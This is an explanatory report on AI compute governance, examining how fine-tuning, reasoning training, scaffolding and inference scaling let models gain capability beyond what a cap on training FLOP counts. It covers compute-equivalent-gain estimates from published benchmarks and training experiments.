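# Post-training enhancements and inference scaling under a cap on AI training compute

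## What a training-compute cap counts and leaves out

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on the computation that a developer may use to train one AI model. This computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Some laws already use training compute to decide which models need testing and reporting. A cap is stricter because it forbids training beyond the limit.

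A cap on training compute limits AI capabilities only to the extent that they depend on the compute it counts. After a model's main training, a developer can improve it by training it further on chosen tasks, giving it software tools, or letting it work longer on each question. These steps may add little or nothing to the model's training FLOP, so two models with the same training FLOP can differ widely in what they can do.

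Figures from late 2026 show that models with nearly the same pretraining loss can differ widely in ability. The developers OpenAI and Anthropic each published this loss for their models, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first and traditionally largest stage of training. According to a Chinese-language report on the charts, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, and o3 is barely lower at 0.902. On an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), the three score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than any of them, 0.876, yet scores only 137. Equal loss does not establish equal FLOP, so this is not a clean experiment, but it does show how much models can improve after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing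 the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

The commentator thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from the same data that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, except for GPT-4.5, came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so the pattern is not permanent.

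### Why cap FLOP and not ability

An alternative to capping training compute is to limit what models can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence and would cap training at 10^24 FLOP, considers this ideal. But its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* rejects the approach on the grounds that people learn a model's abilities only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. A developer can estimate the FLOP total before training, because it depends almost entirely on the model's size and the amount of data, both of which the developer chooses.

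Outsiders can also check how much compute a training run used. Multiplying a chip's known speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), by its running time gives a quantity of FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A company that rents out chips can do this calculation without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to game. A developer can tune a model to do worse on a particular test and lose little of value, but using fewer FLOP with the same methods produces a weaker model.

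A cap's weakness is that FLOP tracks ability only loosely. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. They conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too poor a proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is how a cap uses it. The disagreement depends on whether evaluators could safely examine a dangerous model once it exists. If they could, a limit on tested ability would be the better rule. Otherwise, a compute cap is better because compute, though a cruder measure, is available before the model exists.

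Training compute has also been getting worse as a proxy for capability. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes post-training, and a reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more.

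In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, which is pretraining loss in another form. This measure would capture improvements in pretraining methods, which a FLOP count misses, but would still leave out everything that reinforcement learning adds.

### The stages of a model's life

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its parameters or weights, which together determine what text it produces. It handles text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. During pretraining the model predicts its way through an enormous general dataset, and the training program keeps adjusting all the weights to make the predictions better. The standard approximation for the cost is:

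training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six has a simple origin. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how each weight should change takes roughly twice as much again, which is 4 more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^12, or about 10^24 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's rate that is a week's work for some 5,400 A100 chips running at full speed, which real training runs never quite reach. (Some models send each token through only part of the network. For those, the number that matters is the active parameters, the ones a given token actually uses.)

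Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a smaller, more selective dataset. The weights change again, and the same formula applies with far fewer tokens. Heim and Koessler say fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pretraining, which would mean about 17 billion tokens for the example model.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and the training program shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, mostly takes this form. The weights change here too, but the computation includes both running the model and updating it. Producing an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and learning from it takes about 6 more. If the developer discards most attempts, most of the compute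 goes to running the model, even though all of it is used during a training stage. A rule that limits "training compute" has to specify whether the discarded attempts count.

Scaffolding is ordinary software around a model that gives it memory, tools and repeated attempts, or has several copies work together. It does not change the model's weights, and writing it takes hardly any FLOP. The added compute is used when the scaffolded model runs, because it processes many more tokens per task.

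Inference is the running of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the cost is:

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters per token

For the example model this is 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The formula omits the work of looking back over earlier text, so it understates the compute used in very long attempts. If a user raises the token budget, the number of tokens the model may process on one attempt, from 1,000 to 100,000, the attempt can take up to 2 × 10^16 FLOP. That is a hundred times more than before, but only one fifty-millionth of the training compute. Raising performance in this way is called inference scaling, and a cap on training compute does not limit it. Across all users, the example model's inference compute matches its training compute after about 5 trillion tokens. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that widely used systems can exceed their training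 compute by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Which of these stages count toward the total is a matter of convention. According to the same article, estimates of training compute usually include only the final pretraining run. Heim and Koessler defend that choice because the known scaling laws, which relate performance to compute, concern pretraining, and because fine-tuning adds little to the total. They also argue that if fine-tuning counted, regulators would have to keep re-measuring the same model as other companies repeatedly fine-tuned it.

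Heim and Koessler wrote before the first reasoning models came out, and the second of those reasons may no longer hold, though Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, finds too little public data on post-training compute to establish a trend. If pretraining and post-training share one limit, counting post-training also hardly restrains developers when it uses little compute. A stage that uses 1% as much compute as pretraining might make the model much better, and a developer could make room for it by cutting pretraining by 1%.

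### Putting the gains in units of compute

Judging how far such techniques undermine a cap on training compute requires expressing their benefit in units of training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) does this for post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after pretraining, whether or not they change its weights. It measures a model's performance with and without an enhancement, then estimates how much training compute an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced score. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is that amount divided by the original model's training compute. Both amounts must assume training that is as efficient as possible, because otherwise the ratio would partly reflect wasted compute.

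Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets 40% of a set of arithmetic questions right, and 55% once it can use a calculator. If a model without a calculator would need 5 × 10^24 FLOP to reach 55%, the CEG is 5.

The calculator's CEG of 5 applies only to arithmetic. The calculator does nothing for the model's translations, whereas five times more pretraining would probably improve both, and Davidson and colleagues warn against reading a CEG as a measure of general usefulness. They also had to rely on other people's published results, which seldom include a plain model that exactly matches the enhanced one. Often they could show only that a small enhanced model beats a larger plain one, so the CEG is at least the ratio of the two models' training compute. Most of the techniques they surveyed had an estimated CEG above 5.

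Effective compute turns the ratio into a total by multiplying training compute by the gains in efficiency since some reference date. The model with the calculator was trained with 10^24 FLOP but has 5 × 10^24 effective FLOP on arithmetic. Researchers more often apply the term to training methods. If a developer now needs a third of the FLOP that the same result took at the reference date, then 10^24 FLOP today count as 3 × 10^24 effective FLOP.

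Epoch AI points out that this multiplication can mislead in two ways. One involves distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation lets a developer match the stronger model with much less compute but not surpass it, so the saving is not a true multiplier at the frontier.

A single multiplier assumes that a technique helps small and large models equally, but some techniques do not. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind current language models, had an advantage over an older design that grew from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Epoch AI also thinks that reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. This somewhat strengthens the case for a cap. If post-training needs a strong model to work on, limiting pretraining also limits what post-training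 can add, and gains measured on today's largest models would overstate what it could add under a low cap.

### Level and rate

A one-off gain requires a single reduction in the cap, while a recurring gain requires the cap to keep falling. Suppose negotiators want no model to exceed what 10^24 FLOP of pretraining could achieve without enhancements on the day the agreement starts. If a single new technique has a CEG of 10, the cap has to be 10^23 FLOP and can stay there. If methods instead improve threefold every year, the cap can start at 10^24 FLOP but must drop to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two and 3.7 × 10^22 after three. Soon after the second year, the recurring gain requires a lower cap than the one-off gain does.

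The estimates that Epoch AI collects include a one-time gain of roughly tenfold from early reasoning models and several figures of around threefold per year for pretraining. Readers who compare these can easily mistake the one-time multiple for an annual rate. The distinction can also become unclear, because a new one-off gain every year amounts to a recurring gain. How long new gains keep arriving depends partly on whether the agreement restricts research as well as training.

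If negotiators base the cap on what finished models of a given size can do with their reasoning training and tools, it already accounts for the gains from these additions, and only later gains require a correction. If they consider only pretraining, they will set the cap too high. Whatever its level, the cap doesn't cover pre-cap models, which developers trained before the agreement and people may keep using and modifying.

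Negotiators could respond in three ways. The simplest is to keep a single cap on training compute but set it lower, or make it fall faster, so that even a heavily enhanced model stays below the level of ability they fear. This works if the gains from enhancement are bounded and reasonably predictable, but it also rules out harmless models that nobody would have enhanced. Second, they could set a separate, much smaller limit on post-training, which would also cover models trained before the cap. This makes sense if the large gains come from stages that change the weights and inspectors can detect training runs that small. It would not limit scaffolding. Third, they could limit inference, either per task or by capping the number of chips one operator may run together. This would be the most intrusive option, since it restricts the use of models as well as their development, and the case for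 it depends on how much training compute a longer token budget can replace.

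## Gains estimated from published benchmark scores

Each of these responses depends on how large the gains are. The best-known figures come from researchers who used existing test scores, without training any models, to estimate how much extra pretraining would have brought the same improvement. Davidson and colleagues did this in December 2023 for a wide range of techniques, and Epoch AI did it in August 2025 for the first reasoning models. Davidson and colleagues did their survey jointly with Epoch AI, so the two estimates share a method and probably some of its errors.

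### The 2023 survey

The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C is a model's training compute and C′ is the training compute a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced score. Davidson and colleagues add that the extra training must use the same kind of general data as the original pretraining. Otherwise the comparison would be between two ways of preparing for the test.

C′ is hard to estimate. With enough money, a researcher could train plain models of increasing size until one matched the enhanced model. The survey instead relies on published pairs in which a small enhanced model beats a larger plain one, so many of its figures are lower bounds. Where one benchmark offered several such pairs, Davidson and colleagues usually kept the one with the highest ratio. This is sound if a technique helps models of every size equally, because the highest lower bound is then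 the most informative, but if the technique helps some sizes more than others, the rule selects the size it helps most.

Scaffolding is one of the survey's five categories. Tool enhancements teach a model to use tools such as a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives, for instance by placing a few solved problems before the real one. Solution choice means generating many answers and picking one to submit. Data enhancements produce more or better material for fine-tuning.

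Toolformer, from the tools category, is a good case to work through. Its developers started from GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters that took 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to pretrain, and fine-tuned it to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps of 128 text sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 262 million tokens in all. By the usual formula that comes to

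6 × (6 × 10^9) × (2.62 × 10^8) ≈ 10^19 FLOP,

less than a thousandth of the pretraining. The result beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and 3.1 × 10^23 divided by 1.5 × 10^22 is a little over 20, so the CEG on those tests exceeds 20.

On other question-answering tests, the largest model Toolformer beat was OPT-66B, which took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the survey gives only a lower bound of 7 for the CEG. Toolformer did not significantly improve on translation, although one of its tools was a translator, and the CEG there is about 1. Some of the apparent gain in all of these figures may come from differences in design and training data, because GPT-J, GPT-3 and OPT belong to different model families.

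For other techniques the estimates spread much further:

| Technique | CEG, by test | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the plain model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (asking the model to reason step by step) | Above 9 on several maths and commonsense tests; above 67 on a letter-joining task; less on others | None | Up to 10 |
| Agent program (LATS) | Above 10 on programming problems; about 400 on questions that need several facts | None | About 80 |
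| Verification (a second model picks the best of 100 answers) | Above 26 on maths word problems | 0.05% | 200 |
| Memory retrieval (looking up similar text) | 43 on one text-prediction test; 8 to 17 on another; almost none on two more | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| Cleaned science data with majority voting (Minerva) | 6 and 12 on two easier tests; 2,400 and 1.2 million on two harder ones | 10% | Above 16 or above 64, by test |
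| Instruction tuning (InstructGPT) | Above 3,900 on human preference; above 130 on three language tests; none on many others | 0.3% | 1 |

The one-time compute requirements are all small, but they are for an older generation of models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training until around September 2024, when researchers found ways to scale up post-training for reasoning models.

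Running costs vary far more, and Davidson and colleagues found that techniques with a higher CEG tended to cost more either in fine-tuning or at each use. Their table understated at least one of these costs, listing 80 model calls for LATS to work on a programming problem. Lifland, Becker and Campos extended the survey for the AI risk assessment organisation SaferAI in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (2024). They recounted the calls and got about 168, which the LATS developers confirmed.

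Verification is one of the better-supported entries. Researchers had a model attempt 7,500 training problems many times, then fine-tuned a copy of it to predict which attempts were correct. At test time, the original model generates 100 solutions and the copy picks one. A 6-billion-parameter model with verification beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had only ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems. Both came from the GPT-3 family and were pretrained on the same number of tokens, so their pretraining compute is proportional to their size, and the larger model used about 29 times as much.

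The LATS estimates are weaker. LATS has a model try several next steps, test or criticise each one, and continue from the most promising. On the programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored plain GPT-4. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 10 is the ratio of the two models' training compute, which is undisclosed and estimated at about 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The CEG of 400 is weaker still because it is extrapolated from only two data points. On the questions used for that estimate, GPT-4 had scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with about ten times the compute, and LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent method called ReAct. Davidson and colleagues assumed that every further 15 points would require another tenfold increase in compute, which gives 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call the result very uncertain.

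### What produces the extreme values

The 1.2 million figure comes from the same kind of extrapolation. Minerva is a version of the language model PaLM, fine-tuned on scientific text that kept the mathematical notation usually removed in cleaning. With majority voting, it answers each question many times and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues plotted the plain PaLM models' scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, against the logarithm of their compute. They fitted a straight line and extended it to the score of the smallest Minerva with voting. The smallest PaLM took roughly 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so a gain of 1.2 million times corresponds to about 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP, over 2,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some of these numbers look implausibly high.

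When a benchmark score rises slowly with pretraining compute, gaining even a few points takes a very large increase in compute. A huge CEG can therefore mean either that the technique is powerful or that extra pretraining does little for that benchmark. In the second case, a cap on pretraining compute barely limits the ability being tested, and dividing the cap by the CEG will not fix that.

InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 has other problems. It is based on how often human judges preferred the model's answers, which is what the last stage of training had optimised the model for. It is also the product of two estimates. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations was worth more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and reinforcement learning on top of that was worth more than a further 130-fold increase. Multiplying them is valid only if the demonstrations would help a model 130 times larger just as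 much. A footnote to the same calculation gives 4 instead of 30, which would make the total 520. On three tests of truthfulness and summarising, a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which supports the figure of 130 for those tests. Many other language tests showed no gain.

In their survey, Davidson and colleagues took their main figure for chain of thought from the PaLM models. Every PaLM model was pretrained on 780 billion tokens, which is about 98 tokens per parameter for the smallest and only 1.4 for the largest. Because the largest model was badly undertrained for its size, scaling up improved scores less than it should have, and chain of thought looked better by comparison. As a check, they repeated the estimate with scores from a different family of models, at 52 and 175 billion parameters, which they thought were less undertrained. On seven of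 eight tests, the CEG was between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, a maths test, the larger model did worse than the smaller one when neither used chain of thought, and the method gave a meaningless CEG of 0.05, even though chain of thought had raised the larger model's score by more than ten points.

The estimate for one well-known technique fell from above 9 to about 1.5 when the models and tests changed. Part of the drop occurred because the second set of tests was less mathematical. Lifland and colleagues chose 3 as a compromise but had no strong reason for that figure.

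Davidson and colleagues estimate that the typical CEG is between 5 and 30 on relevant benchmarks. They have little confidence in any single estimate but think that the estimates are informative together. Averaging the estimates reduces random error but not a bias that most of them share. Developers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well, and they are more likely to include a larger plain model for comparison when the comparison favors the technique. This selection inflates the average, though many of the figures are lower bounds, which partly or fully offsets it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, but the second look at chain of thought suggests that the upward bias can be considerable. The survey supports little more than the claim that a technique typically helps as much as several times more pretraining would on the tasks it suits.

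### The first reasoning models

By 2025 developers were applying reasoning training to nearly all of their leading models. OpenAI's o1 is probably GPT-4o with this training, and it scores far higher than GPT-4o on maths and science benchmarks. Epoch AI asked how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's scores.

Its method uses a curve instead of the survey's pairs. The analysts plotted the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near the lowest and highest possible scores. They then read off the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute of the model without reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice PhD-level science questions, this ratio was roughly 9 for o1 at its high setting relative to GPT-4o.

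They repeated this for two sets of competition maths problems and for other versions of o1 and o3. They also tried it on Anthropic's models, treating Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, centred around 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute of these models.

The Claude models also allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from training and how much from longer thinking, because users can run Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without a long period of thinking before it answers. Its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet reflects mainly training when thinking is off, and both training and thinking when it is on. Epoch AI divided the larger gain by the smaller and found that the two contributed about equally. Because the contributions multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about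 3.2 from each. However, even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the gain attributed to training came from longer output. Turning thinking on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. A different token budget would change both the total gain and the split.

Reasoning training also helps with a much wider range of tasks than most techniques from 2023. When Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts across its collection of benchmarks, only about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the rest showed gains of more than five percentage points. The exceptions include a creative writing test and GeoBench, in which the model guesses where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly also saw very little improvement in personal writing and editing from an early version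 of o1.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success, which is available in maths but not in fiction writing. Epoch AI thinks this is probably right but notes some cases that don't fit well. On AidanBench, which tests open-ended creative answers, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model with a reputation for good writing and probably more training compute. The larger problem is that benchmarks mostly consist of closed questions with checkable answers, where reasoning training works best, so the share of ordinary work that gains nothing could be well above 10%.

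### How far to trust the tenfold figure

Some of the errors in this estimate have a known direction. The curve relates the GPT models' scores to compute alone, but OpenAI's pretraining methods also improved from one model to the next. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute came with methods twice as efficient. A gain of 10 on the curve would then be a true gain of 20, because a developer who used GPT-4o's methods throughout would need 20 times the compute for the same improvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that leaving out the better methods risks understating the gain.

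Uncertainty about which models to pair could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, and Anthropic has said only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking is an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the later model also had better pretraining, the calculation attributes that improvement to reasoning. Only a controlled experiment comparing the same base model with and without the reasoning training would separate the two effects. The direction of any bias from contamination is less clear. Test questions that leaked into a reasoning model's training data would exaggerate its gain, while leaks into the older models' data would distort the curve.

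The shape of the curve also adds noise. Lifland and colleagues fitted a similar sigmoid to scores on HumanEval, the set of programming problems in the LATS comparison. On their curve, going from 45% to 55% takes about 2.2 times more compute, and going from 85% to 95% takes about 11 times more. A lucky run or a few faulty questions therefore hardly change the estimated gain in the middle of the range but can multiply it near the top. This may partly explain why the estimates for reasoning models span two orders of magnitude. The estimates also follow no consistent pattern across model families. The gain was larger on the mock contest than on the easier maths problems for the GPT models, but smaller for the Claude models.

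The largest gains may not correspond to a training run that anyone could carry out. Epoch AI points out that there is not enough text to pretrain a model many orders of magnitude larger than the largest of 2025, and synthetic text would probably change how performance grows with scale. A developer could not have matched an enhancement with a CEG of 100 by scaling up pretraining.

A fair estimate of the gain for the first reasoning models on maths and science questions is a factor of about ten, though it could be a few times higher or lower. This estimate is based on two model families and three benchmarks, two of which test maths.

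There are few comparable estimates for later models. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls for better measures of gains that do not come from the base model. To show how large such gains could be, it cites the 2023 survey for a factor of 1,000 from specialised data. The survey's nearest figure for fine-tuning data is Minerva's 1,700 on MATH without voting, which is one of the straight-line extrapolations and a weak basis for policy.

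Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares trends on four measures of ability. On three of them, which lean heavily on maths and programming, reasoning models show a one-off jump and then progress two to three times faster than that of non-reasoning models. On the fourth, WeirdML, which allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, progress did not speed up, although only about a year of earlier data exists for comparison. If the faster trend is real, an estimate for o1 includes the jump but not the faster progress that followed, so the gain in maths and programming is probably well above ten by now. However, the trend does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because heavier reinforcement learning and larger token budgets arrived within the same few months.

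### Where the unit breaks down

Gains can also vary with a model's size, a problem with CEGs that better data would not fix. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) addresses this by making the CEG a function of compute, f(C). If a plain method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance, the improved method needs C/f(C). A CEG of 10 then holds only at one stated amount of compute.

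When the gain varies with model size, it also depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose that an enhanced model trained with 10^23 FLOP matches a plain one trained with 10^24, and that an enhanced model trained with 10^24 matches a plain one trained with 3 × 10^25. At 10^24 FLOP, the upward gain is 30, because a plain model would need 30 times as much compute to match the enhanced one. The downward gain is 10, because a developer could use the technique to match the plain model with a tenth of the compute. Davidson and colleagues use the upward definition and acknowledge that the downward one is equally valid. A regulator worried about what a plain model trained with 10^24 FLOP can do needs the downward definition.

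Evidence on how gains change with model size is mixed. Chain of thought usually helps larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that small chess models improved faster during reinforcement learning after longer pretraining. But Lifland and colleagues report that OpenAI said GPT-4 gains less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 did.

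The method fails more fundamentally when no plain model can do the task. No amount of pretraining lets a language model run a chemistry experiment or explore Minecraft without scaffolding, so there is no C′ to put in the formula. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no CEG for most of the agent programs they describe. Lifland and colleagues make the same point about tasks that involve acting on the internet, where a much stronger model without a connection would probably do worse than GPT-4 with one. A list of CEGs leaves out some of the largest changes that scaffolding makes, including several that directly affect how dangerous a model is.

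### Why the gains cannot simply be multiplied

Developers normally use many enhancements at once. Davidson and colleagues doubt that it is ever right to multiply the CEGs of techniques aimed at the same task, and expect the combined gain to be much lower than the product. For tools (20), verification (26) and chain of thought (9), the product is 4,680. The combined gain is probably lower because the techniques fix some of the same errors. A calculator, for example, prevents arithmetic slips that a verifier would otherwise catch.

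Few papers report scores for techniques both separately and together. The AlphaCode paper comes close. AlphaCode is a system for programming contests, and its developers added six improvements one after another to a model with a billion parameters. With 1,000 candidate programs per problem, the share of problems it solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the six steps lowered the score slightly, and most of the gain came from two. All six together had a CEG of about 6. For Minerva, the effect of voting varied widely between tests. Voting raised the estimated CEG from 5 to 6 on one of the easier tests, from 5 to 12 on the other, and from 67 to 2,400 on one of the harder ones. That last increase may be due more to the straight-line method than to voting.

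Lifland and colleagues tried to put numbers on the overlap. They first marked each CEG down to what they guessed it would be on an average task. A browsing tool worth 20 on question answering, for example, became 8, because they thought it would help with about two of their five main types of task. They then combined techniques within each category by raising the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1, which they called its composability. A power of 1 means that the gains multiply in full, and a power of 0 means that the newcomer adds nothing. For the three tools in their table, browsing was worth 8, text retrieval 2 and Toolformer 7. Full multiplication would give 112. With powers of 0.2 for retrieval and 0.3 for Toolformer, the total is

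8 × 2^0.2 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16.

To combine the five categories they ranked the totals from largest to smallest and discounted each one more heavily than the last:

total CEG = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

The formula raises each category total to a power before multiplying them together, and each power is 0.6 times the one before. The totals for late 2023 were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into about 45,000, while plain multiplication would give about 860 million.

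Even 45,000 is hard to believe, because Lifland and colleagues think it practically impossible that any set of enhancements could bring GPT-2 up to GPT-4's level in competitive programming, which would cap the gain there below 10,000. The answer also depends heavily on the constant of 0.6, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Lifland and colleagues' totals grow by a factor of 10 a year with a constant of 0.6, about 4 with 0.3 and about 40 with 0.8, and they ask readers not to take the number too seriously. Part of the growth comes from developers spending more compute on running their enhancements, and the method does not correct for this. For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that enhancements add a factor of 3 a year.

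On the questions that need several facts, Lifland and colleagues estimated a larger gain from combining LATS and ReAct than full multiplication predicts. They put the gain from ReAct alone at about 4, from LATS alone at about 400 and from the two together at about 1,850, compared with a predicted 1,600. They had expected heavy overlap, with LATS more or less replacing ReAct. This was their only direct test of a combination, and they raised their general estimate of how well techniques combine because of it. The result deserves less weight than they gave it, because all three figures use the same assumption that 15 points are worth a factor of ten, here extended to 49 points, and because questions of this type suit agent programs unusually well.

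Combining enhancements can multiply their running costs even when it does not multiply their gains. If a developer applied verification, at 200 times the usual cost, to each of the 168 calls that LATS makes, the combination would cost 33,600 times as much to run as the plain model. Lifland and colleagues had meant to consider only enhancements that cost up to 100 times as much to run, and verification and LATS each exceed that limit. The best combination within a fixed budget may therefore include only a few enhancements.

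After the exercise, Lifland and colleagues doubted the unit itself and recommended that later work mostly track raw scores. They propose holding one base model fixed, running it on a set of benchmarks with many combinations of enhancements, and recording how the scores change. Code for many of the techniques is freely available, so this would need no new pretraining, though they expect practical difficulties in making the techniques work together.

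## Training experiments on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Published scores rarely isolate the effect of post-training, because the models being compared usually differ in other ways too. Some researchers have therefore trained their own models, changing the post-training or the base model and holding the rest fixed. Their budgets are small compared with those of the leading developers, so the experiments are better evidence of how the gains from post-training vary than of how large they are in the strongest models.

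### The reinforcement-learning cycle

Reasoning training repeats its cycle of attempts, scoring and weight updates, often thousands of times. In the version that Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, each cycle starts with 48 maths problems. The model writes 16 attempts at each, of up to 14,336 tokens, most of which are for thinking before the answer. In the simplest scoring scheme, an attempt gets 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then works out each attempt's advantage:

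advantage = score − average score of the 16 attempts at the same problem

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one has −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. This requires a way to check answers, but no worked solutions. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, even though generating the attempts used compute.

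Each reinforcement learning update changes the attempts the model would write, so the next cycle needs new ones. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with pretraining, where most compute goes to passes over a fixed dataset. In the measurements it collects, generating attempts takes roughly 70% or 85% of each cycle's time, and over 90% when outputs are long.

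Generation accounts for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the time. Its share of the FLOP is about a quarter if the model learns from every attempt (2 FLOP per active parameter per token, against 6 for learning). Generation is slow because the model writes one token at a time, and the chips must keep loading the weights from memory. During the update, a chip can process all the tokens of a finished attempt together. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory bandwidth as the main constraint on generation, and puts one round for a 32-billion-parameter model at 15 to 20 minutes.

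When Epoch AI converts training compute into costs, it assumes that chips reach only 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pretraining. An inspector who multiplied chip-hours by peak speed would overstate the FLOP used in both stages, especially in reinforcement learning.

Scoring takes almost no compute when a simple rule checks the final answer, but it takes more when a second model grades the reasoning. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) gave small models roughly equal FLOP budgets and varied how each budget was divided. For a 3-billion-parameter model with rule-based scoring, the runs with the highest training reward spent about 72% of the budget on updates. With a 7-billion-parameter grader, that share fell to about 44% because the grader used part of the budget. The best maths accuracy was nearly the same, at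 71.4% with the grader and 70.8% when a rule checked only the final answer.

### Reasoning data or a larger model

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) asked whether a developer with a fixed budget should teach a model to reason or fine-tune a larger model to answer directly. They had a 235-billion-parameter teacher model answer each prompt twice, once with reasoning mode on and once with it off. They then fine-tuned student models of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on one set of answers or the other, and tested them on 18 benchmarks. This is distillation and involves no reinforcement learning, but the comparison is unusually clean because only the reasoning text differs.

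Among students of equal size, those that had learned to reason did better in 28 of 40 comparisons. On open-ended maths questions, the 3-billion-parameter student that had learned to reason scored 55.4, compared with 53.6 for the 14-billion-parameter student that had not. But the reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times longer and took correspondingly more compute to train on. At equal training compute, larger instruction-tuned models, which learned only the direct answers, did better at every scale tested. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model performed about as well as a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model and took 5 times less compute to train. The gap was narrower on open-ended tasks. In maths, the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model took 1.6 times less compute to train than a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a similar score.

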